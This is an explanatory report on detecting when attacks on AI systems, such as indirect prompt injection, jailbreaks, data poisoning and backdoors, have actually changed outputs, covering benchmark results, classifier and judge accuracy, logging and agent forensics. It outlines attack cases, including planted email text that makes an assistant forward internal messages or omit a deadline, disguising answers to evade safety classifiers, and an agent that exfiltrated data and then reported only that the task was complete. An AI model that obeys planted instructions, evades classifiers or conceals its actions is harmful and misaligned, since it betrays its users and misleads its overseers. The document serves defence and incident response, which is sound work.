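# Detecting that an attack has altered an AI system's outputs or disrupted its operation

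## Attacks, their effects, and why the two are detected separately

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system work against the people who run it or rely on it. Some attacks fail, while others change what the system says or does, or stop it from working. Detecting an attempted attack is a separate task from detecting that it succeeded, and the two use different evidence.

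An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, databases or code execution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes an attack on an agent that works as an email assistant. The attacker sends a message with hidden text telling the assistant to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. Later, the user asks for a summary of the inbox. If the attack fails, the assistant only writes the summary. If it succeeds, the assistant forwards the messages as though the user had asked for that. The attacker does the same thing in both cases, but only the successful attack has an effect, meaning a change in the system's outputs, actions or service that an attacker caused.

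Researchers at Cato AI Labs recently sent Microsoft's Copilot assistant emails with planted instructions. Copilot refused one wording of a request but followed another, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that Microsoft has since patched the flaws and that Cato knew of no affected customers. Real attacks can also be found without evidence that they had an effect. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails carrying hidden instructions for AI assistants. This is good evidence that criminals are trying to manipulate AI assistants, but it does not show that any assistant obeyed.

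Most attacks failed in two public contests. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) collected 208,095 distinct planted emails from participants attacking a simulated email assistant. About 29,000 of them made the assistant call its email tool as the attacker wanted, and about 3,000 did so while also evading the defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts against 13 models of the 2025 generation, or roughly one in 31. Contestants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, so these rates are poor estimates for ordinary traffic. Still, at rates like these, an organisation that treated every planted instruction as a breach would be wrong far more often than right.

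Judging whether an attack worked takes care, because mistakes can change a result completely. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted-instruction attacks on agents, counts an attack as successful only if the agent acts on the instructions or adopts them as part of its task, not if it merely mentions them. *ASPI* (2026) allows five outcomes: full compliance, partial compliance, recognition followed by refusal, no engagement, and unclear. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a reported success rate of 62.8% against a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found a rate of 0% after correcting the test software. The old figure came largely from flawed scoring and from attacks whose text never reached the model. In the corrected test, the model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks but never followed it.

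### The attack classes

Most of the classes below also appear in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, and several of the examples come from it.

| Class | What the attacker does | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Supplies text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions | A typed message makes a support chatbot disclose restricted information | Leaked data, wrong outputs |
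| Indirect prompt injection | Plants such text in content the model reads during its task | Hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward files | Unauthorised actions, leaked data |
| Jailbreak | Finds an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid | An inventive framing gets a chatbot to write harmful text it normally refuses | Forbidden outputs |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a model misclassifies it | Tape on a speed-limit sign makes a driving system read the wrong limit | Wrong outputs |
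| Data poisoning | Plants material in training data, a document store or an agent's memory to change later behaviour | Fake reviews in a training set make a model favour certain products | Wrong outputs, sometimes unauthorised actions |
| Backdoor | Implants hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input | A secret phrase makes a filter label harmful content as safe | Wrong outputs, on triggered inputs only |

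Lost service and higher cost mostly come from floods of requests, or from inputs that take an unusual amount of computing to answer.

The time between an attack and its effect varies widely. A jailbreak and its result usually appear in the same conversation, where one reader can see both. With data poisoning, the attacker may have finished months before the system went into service. When the model later recommends the wrong product in response to a customer's innocent question, a filter that inspects incoming requests has nothing hostile to find. A backdoor is even harder to detect because the system behaves normally on every test input that lacks the trigger.

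The class of an attack also does not determine its effect. A planted email could make an agent leak a file, delete one, or run up a bill, depending on what the attacker asked for and which tools the agent has. It therefore helps to name effects independently of the attack method.

### A vocabulary of effects

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. It now updates ATLAS monthly (MITRE, 2026). A related catalogue of defences, D3FEND, includes the ATLAS definitions, four of which describe what an attack does to its victim.

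MITRE D3FEND's *Erode AI Model Integrity* covers an adversary who feeds a model adversarial data to degrade its performance, so that people lose confidence in it over time. The victim has to try to fix the system and also do by hand the work it was meant to automate. MITRE D3FEND's *Denial of AI Service* covers loss of service, where the adversary either floods the system with requests or crafts inputs that demand heavy and useless computation. AI systems are good targets because their specialised hardware is expensive and easily becomes a bottleneck.

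In MITRE D3FEND's *Cost Harvesting*, the adversary aims to run up the victim's bill. The adversary can send many simple queries, send a few very demanding ones, or use prompts that lead a generative system or agent to consume resources itself. ATLAS distinguishes this from resource hijacking, where the adversary wants the computing power for its own use. MITRE D3FEND's *External Harms* covers damage beyond the system, including financial or reputational harm to the organisation, harm to its users, and harm to the public. Losses to individual victims fall under a separate heading, MITRE D3FEND's *User Harm*, even when they are financial or reputational.

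These terms are useful for describing an incident but less useful as a list of things to monitor, because they partly describe the adversary's intent, which a monitor cannot detect. For example, the definition of Cost Harvesting includes slow responses and unavailability among the possible results, so a team looking at an overloaded service may not know at first whether someone wanted to shut it down or make it expensive to run. Detecting either relies on service and billing measurements. External harms are also hard to monitor because the damage may never appear in the system's own records. ATLAS classifies data theft separately, under exfiltration.

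### Why ordinary monitoring misses many effects

Conventional security monitoring looks for malware, stolen credentials and network intrusions, and operations teams watch for servers that return errors. An attack on a language model may involve none of these. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who manipulates a customer-facing chatbot into revealing another user's data. The request and reply look ordinary on the network, and the reply carries status code 200, the web's standard signal for success, even though its content discloses the other user's data.

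An attack on the email assistant can look like normal use because every component works as its designers intended. The user has logged in properly and asked for something routine. The assistant has permission to send mail, its call to the email tool is well formed, and the mail server accepts the message. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) observes that forwarding a document may be routine collaboration or theft depending on whether the recipient is one of the user's known contacts, and that the text of the step alone is not enough to determine this. A monitor therefore needs to know who the user is and whom they deal with.

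An organisation also cannot count on users to notice an attack. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, text planted in a marketing email instructs the assistant to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a plausible summary and misses the deadline. To succeed in their contest, an attack normally had to carry out the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Concealment can also occur in ordinary testing. In the tests of leading models in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, only one attack succeeded, and the agent sent the data out and then reported only that the user's task was complete. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a satisfactory final answer is weak evidence that no attack succeeded.

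Overload attacks are the main exception. Ordinary monitoring already measures queues, response times and bills, so it shows the effect of an attack even if it does not show the cause.

### The same input can give different outputs

A language model normally chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of weighted possibilities. Two runs on the same input can therefore produce different text, and for an agent, an early difference may lead to a different sequence of actions. Meghnagi and colleagues warn investigators that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next.

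Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, cites benchmark results in which an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts against GPT 5.6 Sol. But Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and if each assistant had a 0.2% chance of obeying, about two of them would obey on average.

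One harmless output does not show that a message is safe. Suppose an investigator resends a suspicious message to the assistant and gets a harmless summary. If the message works one time in 50, a harmless result was 98% likely anyway, and even 15 in a row would occur about 74% of the time (0.98^15). After *n* failures and no successes, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is one in 2,000 for 6,000 failures. But the calculation assumes that the next attempt resembles the earlier ones, and attackers can try something new. Willison (2026) makes this objection about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and advises against deploying a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

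A single harmful output is weak evidence of an attack, because models also make mistakes with no attacker present. An assistant might send the wrong file to the wrong person because it misread the request. Such an output is a good reason to open an investigation, but attributing it to an attack requires further evidence. This could be a record that text planted by an attacker reached the model just before its behaviour changed, or a clear difference in how often the harm occurs with and without that text.

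### How to read a detector's score

Because outcomes vary and attacks are rare, any automatic detector will both raise false alarms and miss some attack effects, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each error. In an invented example, an assistant completes 10,000 tasks in a day, and attacks affect 50 of them.

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector stays silent | Total |
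|---|---|---|---|
| Attack had an effect | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No attack effect | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 45 of the 50 harmful tasks, so its recall, the share of real cases it finds, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 199 of 9,950, or 2%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is only 45 of 244, or about 18%, so about four-fifths of the alarms staff investigate would be false. Precision is low because harmless tasks outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so even a 2% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. On a test set split evenly between the two, the same detector would have a precision of about 98%, so a precision figure means little without the mix of cases used to calculate it.

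Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned the detectors in their contest to keep false alarms below 5%, and the text classifiers among them caught 60–68% of attacks. At that 5% limit, such a classifier would raise nearly 500 false alarms in the day described above and catch 30 to 34 of the 50 real cases, so around 6% of its alarms would be correct.

A planted instruction that the assistant ignored counts as harmless if the aim is to find effects, so an alarm on it is false. The same alarm is correct if the aim is to find attempts. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report these cases separately for their detector of compromised agents. On synthetic data, the detector flagged none of 218 resisted attacks and 2.9% of the legitimate tasks that looked suspicious.

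Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator chooses the level that triggers an alarm. Researchers often compare such detectors by AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless cases score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The attack has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the alarm level or on how rare attacks are, but a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor precision in use.

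AUROC also depends on which attacks go into the comparison. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) ran 2,000 planted-instruction attacks, 800 of them successful, on an open model from the Qwen family and scored several detectors that read the model's internal state. PIShield, which is trained to recognise prompts that contain an injection, had an overall AUROC of 0.793, and Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, had 0.794. PIShield scored 0.898 on the failed attacks and 0.637 on the successful ones, while Attention Tracker scored 0.691 and 0.949. An operator comparing only the overall scores would have had no reason to prefer either detector, although Attention Tracker was far better at detecting the successful attacks.

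## Deciding what counts as a harmful output, and why this resists automation

Before an organisation can detect that an attack has produced a harmful output, someone has to decide which outputs count as harmful. A busy system produces far more outputs than staff can read, so the decision needs a form that software can apply, such as a written content policy, a hard rule that every output must satisfy, or a comparison with what the system should have produced.

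### Three tests that software can apply

A content policy describes the kinds of text that an assistant must not produce, such as threats, instructions for making weapons or other customers' personal details. An output classifier applies the policy by labelling each output as allowed or harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two ways to build one. Traditionally, people label thousands of examples, and the classifier learns from them to recognise harmful outputs. The classifier is not given the policy, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. The newer way is to give a language model both the policy and the output and ask whether the output breaks the policy. Researchers call this model a judge, and its operator can change what it flags by editing the policy.

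Both kinds can detect harm in wording that nobody anticipated, which makes them useful for open-ended conversation. But they miss harm that depends on facts outside the text. For example, a reply containing a home address reads the same whether the address belongs to the customer who asked or to somebody else.

A hard rule for the shop's assistant might be that a refund never exceeds the payment. An ordinary program can check this by comparing two numbers, which takes almost no computation and is rarely wrong if the shop's records are right. The check works no matter how the attacker obtained the refund. But a rule covers only what someone thought to write down. A refund of the right amount to the wrong card passes, and so do fifty small refunds to one attacker unless another rule limits the total. Nobody could write a rule of this kind for most of what the assistant tells customers.

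Checking an output by comparison works when someone knows the right answer. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and its AI assistant tells a customer the limit is 90, comparing the reply with the returns policy exposes the error, even though the reply is polite and plausible. The same approach suits predictive models. For example, a driving system's reading of a speed-limit sign can be compared with the limit on the map.

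Correct labels for live outputs often arrive late, are expensive or never arrive, which makes it hard to judge those outputs automatically. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this among the barriers that practitioners and researchers describe. A team can compare today's mix of outputs with last month's to detect a change, but this doesn't show whether a particular output is wrong.

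Automated judging is easier when a question has a known answer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five small open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, with and without documents to answer from. Claude Opus 4.7 compared the responses with the expected answers and agreed with human annotators on 95–96% of a sample of 100. Agreement was 85% when a model had to determine whether and why a response was a refusal, a task with no single expected answer.

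### Harm depends on the setting

The same kind of error can be trivial in one system and dangerous in another. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* contrasts inaccurate medical guidance with inaccurate trivia, and recommends weighting severity by the system's field, the people affected and the nature of the content, as well as the number of records involved. A related Microsoft blog post adds that severity frameworks can guide judgment but cannot replace it.

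*Safe for Whom?* (2025) measured how context affects the safety of advice about health and money. Model judges scored answers on a seven-point safety scale, with and without information about the user. For highly vulnerable users, the average fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) when the judges had this information. For users with low vulnerability, it stayed at 5 or rose to 6. Because the scores came from models, they don't establish how much harm the advice would have done, but they show that a score based on the text alone can be two points too high for the people most at risk. A participant in one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues draw on similarly said it "changes the stakes" whether the users are children or doctors. Many operators don't know who their users are, and finding out may intrude on users' privacy.

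Some harms also lack a suitable category. Security teams traditionally sort incidents by whether they affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. Microsoft lists harms that fit none of these well, including dangerous instructions, content that targets particular groups, and misuse by untrained people who can now ask for complex actions in plain language. Staff then file these incidents under "other", and whoever reads the queue can't tell serious cases from minor ones. Adding categories helps but makes sorting harder, and Microsoft warns that the longer list creates confusion unless staff are trained to use it.

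Classifiers can have the same gap. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three widely used output classifiers on the same responses. Of the responses to questions about fraud, Llama Guard flagged 14.8%, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma probably flagged so few because its four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, but not fraud. A shop that installed it to protect a refund assistant would have little protection against fraud, the harm it most needed to detect.

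A false but fluent answer is even harder to detect, because it usually breaks no content rule. If an attacker plants a document that makes a pharmacy's assistant state the wrong dose of a medicine, the reply can still sound calm, helpful and on topic. A judge model could check the dose against its own knowledge, but that knowledge may be poor. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger of these two judge models, without internet access, gave wrong answers to 82% of a set of short factual questions. OpenAI does not offer the models as fact-checkers, and larger models contain more factual knowledge, but no model can check an answer against a shop's current returns policy unless someone supplies the policy. Omissions are harder still to detect, because every sentence in the inbox summary that left out a contract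 deadline could have been true.

### People disagree about where the line is

If two careful people label the same output differently, no classifier can agree with both, so human disagreement limits any classifier's measured accuracy. Researchers often measure agreement between two labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

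Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people label 1,275 user prompts that were difficult for existing classifiers. On prompts that more than one person labelled, agreement measured by kappa was 0.55, and the new labels matched those in the original dataset for only 72% of prompts. The researchers chose borderline prompts, so people would agree more often on ordinary traffic. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that language models disagree too, with any two of those it tested giving conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples in a publicly available safety dataset.

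Deciding what counts as harmful is hard partly because definitions are short. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations under six definitions of each category. For hate speech, the labels differed in 3–20 of every 1,000 conversations. For non-violent crime, which can range from copyright infringement to making drugs, they differed in 209–587 of every 1,000. An organisation that adopts a one-paragraph definition of crime therefore leaves much of the decision to the person or model doing the labelling.

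Berlin and Swanda of Cisco replaced the paragraphs with long documents of decision rules, exceptions and worked examples, including one on harassment that runs to more than 300 lines. People could not apply these documents consistently. Three annotators split on 301 of every 1,000 conversations about non-violent crime, compared with 84 for three leading models reading the same text. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the long harassment document cut disagreement between two models over the user's intent from 22.9 per 1,000 to 0.4, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. Models that agree can still be wrong, since they may be applying the same bad rule. Many of the remaining disagreements were about how suspicious to be of the user, which the documents did not settle.

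Their documents also specify separate labels for harmful intent and harmful content, which is useful for detecting attacks. A single "harmful" label would not show whether someone made a harmful request that the model refused or an innocent request produced harmful content, as it might if an attacker had poisoned a document the model read.

### How accurate classifiers and judges are

Classifiers with similar overall alarm rates may flag different outputs. The three that Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard and only 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs involving ShieldGemma. Some responses gave the harmful information correctly and still passed, for example because the model had added that it was for educational purposes only. Agreement with human judgments also varies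 by subject. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones in a test of safety in South Asian languages, and found a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.59 for misinformation and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts.

Judges that accept an editable policy do worse on unfamiliar policies than that flexibility suggests. OpenAI gave its judges several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. Its best internal model scored 52.2%, and the two public ones scored 46.3% and 43.6%. Under this strict scoring, a judge that was right 88% of the time on each of six independent policies would score about 46%. On two older public test sets, the public models had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 79–83%.

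Supplying a policy also does not guarantee that the judge will use it. *LPG* (2026) took samples that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons before answering did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to detect policy violations, did so in only 36%. It apparently relied more on what it had learned about typical violations than on the policy it received.

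Image classifiers have a similar problem. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a classifier called QwenGuard scored 84.6 on its own benchmark and 43.6 on other safety benchmarks. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests for this weakness by pairing one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A team could test a text classifier in the same way before deploying a new policy.

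Attacks make outputs harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected outputs from four open models under five attack methods, kept those that an automatic judge classified as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, about 22%, were harmful. It then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time, and many of the results were close to that. One judge's AUROC on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

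The design makes these judges look worse than they would in ordinary use, because every output had already triggered one judge, which left out the easy harmless cases. The four judges are also older models, such as Llama Guard 3, and a current leading model might do much better. Still, a good score on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how a judge will perform on text that an attack has distorted.

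An attacker can also target the classifier itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some split harmful material into harmless-looking pieces, and others had the model word its answer so that it seemed harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. Such disguises can make the answer less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered a model's score on difficult science questions from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%.

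Anthropic addressed this by judging each output together with the conversation that led to it. Paid testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system, and found 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. With so few cases, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The change also increased the classifiers' computation by half.

These classifiers block what they flag, so their false alarms become false refusals. Cunningham and colleagues ran a later version, which uses less compute, on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. Both figures include correct refusals, so the newer system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries. That rate is very low, but the classifier covers only one narrow subject.

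### When harm is rare

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful outputs and has a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 95 of the 100 harmful outputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of its alarms would be correct. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 336 hours, a full working day for 42 people. If the classifier blocked outputs automatically, it would block nearly 10,000 legitimate answers a day. Berlin and Swanda note that customers switch off a system that blocks too many legitimate conversations.

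The classifier would also miss five harmful outputs a day, among about 990,000 outputs that raised no alarm. Auditing 1,000 of those at random every day would turn up one of the misses about once in 200 days. Even if an audit found nothing, the 3/*n* rule means the true rate could still be up to 3 in 1,000, which would be nearly 3,000 harmful outputs a day. In practice, a team cannot learn from a small random audit whether its classifier catches 95% of harmful outputs, so it has to estimate that from test cases.

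### Ways to cope, and what they cost

One response is to stack classifiers. The first uses little compute and screens everything, and the second uses more compute but examines only what the first flagged. The table continues the example with a second classifier that keeps 95% of the true alarms.

| Set-up | Harmful outputs flagged, of 100 | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
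| One classifier with a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| The 1% classifier, then one that dismisses 99% of its false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| The 1% classifier, then one that dismisses half of its false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

The gain depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges with an overall accuracy of 51–59% were right only 17–30% of the time on outputs that all the other judges had got wrong, so adding a second, similar model may help little. Cunningham and colleagues had better results from pairing an ordinary classifier with a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. Their errors overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. The probe also needs almost no extra computation, because it uses activity the model has already produced, and it passed only about 5.5%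 of traffic to the second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant with two thresholds, in which the more compute-intensive model runs only when the probe's score falls between them.

A stacked system misses any harmful output that its first stage passes. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an online service normally lacks. The slower stage can still use a lot of computing. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. To avoid delay, OpenAI sometimes runs the slower check in parallel with the service, so a user may have read a harmful answer before the check finishes.

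A second approach is to write a narrow policy for each use. The shop could ask whether a reply promises a refund that the returns policy does not allow, rather than whether the reply is harmful. *Shieldstral* (2026) turns every moderation decision into a yes-or-no question of this sort, and its small model reached an F1 score of 91.3% on a test with finely divided categories. Narrow questions leave less room for disagreement, but someone has to write each one, keep it current and notice harmful outputs that none of them covers. False alarms also add up, so ten checks that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless outputs could together flag almost 1% of them. Tools are harder to share when every use has its own tests, as one of the workshop participants quoted by Rao and colleagues complained.

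Human reviewers find more harmful outputs if they sample from those most likely to be harmful. Suppose that four of the five daily misses were among the 1% of unflagged outputs with the highest scores. Auditing 1,000 outputs a day from that group would turn up a miss every two or three days, compared with once in 200 days for a random sample. Berlin and Swanda sampled in a similar way for their tests, taking extra conversations that an existing system had flagged and then reweighting the results to match ordinary traffic. Without the reweighting, the sample would make harm look far more common than it is.

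However, if an attacker disguises a harmful output so well that the classifier scores it as perfectly safe, a risk-weighted sample will never include it, so part of the sample should still be random. Reviewing 1,000 outputs a day at two minutes each would take about four people. They would spend much of their time reading disturbing material. Microsoft recommends rotating reviewers and giving them regular breaks, but acknowledges that this reduces how much a team can review.

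When a system can act, its actions are often easier to judge than its words. For example, the record shows whether an email went to an address outside the company, while people may disagree about whether it sounds suspicious. A check can also run before the action takes effect, so it can prevent harm as well as detect it. Some rules need a model to interpret them. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tests how well models can judge whether an agent broke a written policy, using 59,997 pairs of a policy and the agent's recorded steps. The set is balanced between violations and compliant cases, so precision measured on it would not carry over to live use.

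Checking actions requires the organisation to intercept every tool call and write rules for every tool, and each rule will sometimes delay legitimate work. Even then, a permitted action can be harmful if the attacker has changed its purpose. The approach also doesn't help with a chatbot that only produces text. If the pharmacy's assistant states the wrong dose, checks on its tools can't catch the error, because the customer acts on it, not the assistant.

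## The records to keep and the rehearsals to run beforehand

Checks on outputs and actions can use only what the system has recorded. If an organisation learns in June that its AI assistant forwarded confidential files in March, its investigators have to rely on the records the organisation was keeping at the time. Logging therefore has to be in place before an attack, and a rehearsal is the best way to find out whether it works.

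### What to log

CoSAI's framework lists the telemetry (automatically collected operating data) that investigators need from an AI system. The table below draws on those lists and adds memory writes, for which the framework has no separate field.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Time, and identity of the user or program | Who did this, and in what order did things happen? |
| Full input | What did the user or attacker ask for? |
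| Full output | Did the system produce something harmful or disclose private data? |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and settings | What had the operator told the model to do, and had anyone changed it? |
| Model name and version | Which model produced this, and did the trouble begin with an update or an unauthorised swap? |
| Retrieved documents | What did the model read before it answered? |
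| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the agent do, and to which file, account or address? |
| Memory writes | What did the agent save that could affect later sessions, and where did it come from? |
| Tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) | Did someone make the system do an unusual amount of work? |
| Latency (response time) | When did the service slow down, and for which requests? |
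| Session identifier | Which of these records belong to the same conversation or task? |

For the email assistant that forwarded a month of messages, the tool call would contain the outside address, the retrieved email would contain the hidden instruction, and the session identifier would connect the two. If the log held only tool names, an investigator would learn only that the assistant had sent an email, which is routine for it.

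CoSAI also recommends keeping the logs of the systems around the model, such as web servers and databases. These logs give investigators a second record of the same event. A mail server's log would include the forwarded message even if the assistant's own log had missed it. CoSAI recommends tracking which user inputs enter later training sets, too. Otherwise, a team that discovers poisoned examples can't tell which versions of the model were trained on them.

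### Why investigators can't recreate the records later

CoSAI advises storing a language model's raw output because, unlike most software, the model may respond differently when an investigator repeats the input. A classifier's verdict alone is not enough, because staff need the original text to judge the output again if the classifier was wrong or the organisation later changes its policy.

Agents make this harder because their behaviour depends on much more than the user's request. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, send messages and schedule tasks. They copied the disk before and after each action and compared the copies to see what the agent had left behind. A request for a reminder could make OpenClaw create a scheduled job on one occasion and edit a file of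 periodic tasks on another. They fixed every condition they could control and still did not get identical behaviour.

OpenClaw's session transcripts were a rich source of evidence. They contain the messages, the arguments and result of each tool call, and any change of model during the session. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript but leaves it on the disk. When OpenClaw starts a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as coming from a user, so a careless investigator could blame a person for something the main agent had decided.

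But OpenClaw does not permanently store the context, the full text that the model receives at each step. It assembles this text from the system prompt, the conversation, memory files and descriptions of the available tools, and most of these change over time. Gruber and Hilgert could recover earlier versions of some files from the agent's reads and edits in the transcript, but this doesn't work for a file that the user edited directly. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary, so the transcript may contain messages that the model no longer received.

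In these tests, separate runtime logs filled part of the gap by including snapshots of the tools available to the model. Logs can also expose tampering, because a tool call that appears in them but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript. However, OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts. Restarting a misbehaving agent, a natural first reaction, could therefore destroy evidence unless someone copies the logs first. The study covers one version of a fast-changing product, so the details will differ elsewhere. But any agent that assembles its context afresh at each step will lose that context unless the developer saves it.

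Saving the context takes much less storage if the operator stores repeated text only once. Suppose an agent calls its model 20 times per task, with an average context of 30,000 tokens at about four bytes each. Saving every context in full takes 2.4 MB per task, or 24 GB a day for 10,000 tasks. Most of that is repetition, because each call includes nearly everything in the previous one. If each task involves 50,000 tokens of distinct text, storing each piece once, along with a list of the pieces used in each call, takes only about 2 GB a day.

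### Privacy against evidence

A complete log contains everything users typed, which may include health problems, passwords and confidential documents, so it puts those users at risk and is an attractive target for thieves. One participant in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked how to review logs "in a privacy preserving manner", which Rao and colleagues treat as an open problem. Removing names is not enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activity could still help an outsider identify its user, according to research they review.

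Operators can log metadata, such as who used the system and which files it opened, separately from the text of the conversation. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot records the user, the time, the model version, and the files or emails that Copilot accessed, with their sensitivity labels. It also includes flags for suspected jailbreaks and for files in which Microsoft detected a planted instruction. The log contains message identifiers but not the text of the messages.

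In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating incidents with these records. An investigator first establishes who used the system, when, and through which service, then what the system accessed, and only then interprets any alerts. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, the playbook treats a jailbreak flag as a possible attempt, not a confirmed attack. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour is worth checking, but a heavy user or an automated workflow can produce the same pattern. For Azure AI, Microsoft's service for building custom systems, investigators look for combinations of events. If a model's response exposes credentials and someone lists access keys within an hour, an attacker may have used those credentials to gain further access.

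Metadata suits questions about access, such as whether Copilot opened a payroll file for someone with no reason to need it. But it can't show whether a pharmacy's assistant gave the wrong dose, because the metadata would look the same for a right answer and a wrong one.

TechInformed reports that the playbook sends investigators to separate Microsoft compliance tools for the text of prompts and responses. These tools may need to be set up in advance. Security Copilot requires an administrator to opt in before the compliance service can store what users do. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft puts only a transcript identifier in the audit log, and a second service then tries to retrieve the conversation. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that monitoring prompts and responses requires extra capacity and can be costly.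 A customer who first looks into this after an incident may find the text missing.

An organisation that controls its own logging could keep metadata for a long time and text for, say, 30 days, in a store that only investigators can open. This limits the harm from a leak, but the text will be gone if an attack is discovered after two months, as could easily happen with data poisoning. The organisation could keep text longer for conversations that a detector flagged, plus a random sample, but it would still lose most of the conversations in which an attack escaped the detector.

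Software can also replace each name or account number with a code, using the same code every time so that an investigator could still see that one customer's account number had turned up in another customer's conversation. But the software misses some personal details. It could also hide the attacker's email address, so someone trusted has to hold the key that matches the codes to the original details.

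CoSAI recommends setting retention periods when designing the system. For agents, tool calls are worth keeping longer than conversations because they usually contain less personal text and record the actions that can do the most damage.

### What the provider and the customer can each see

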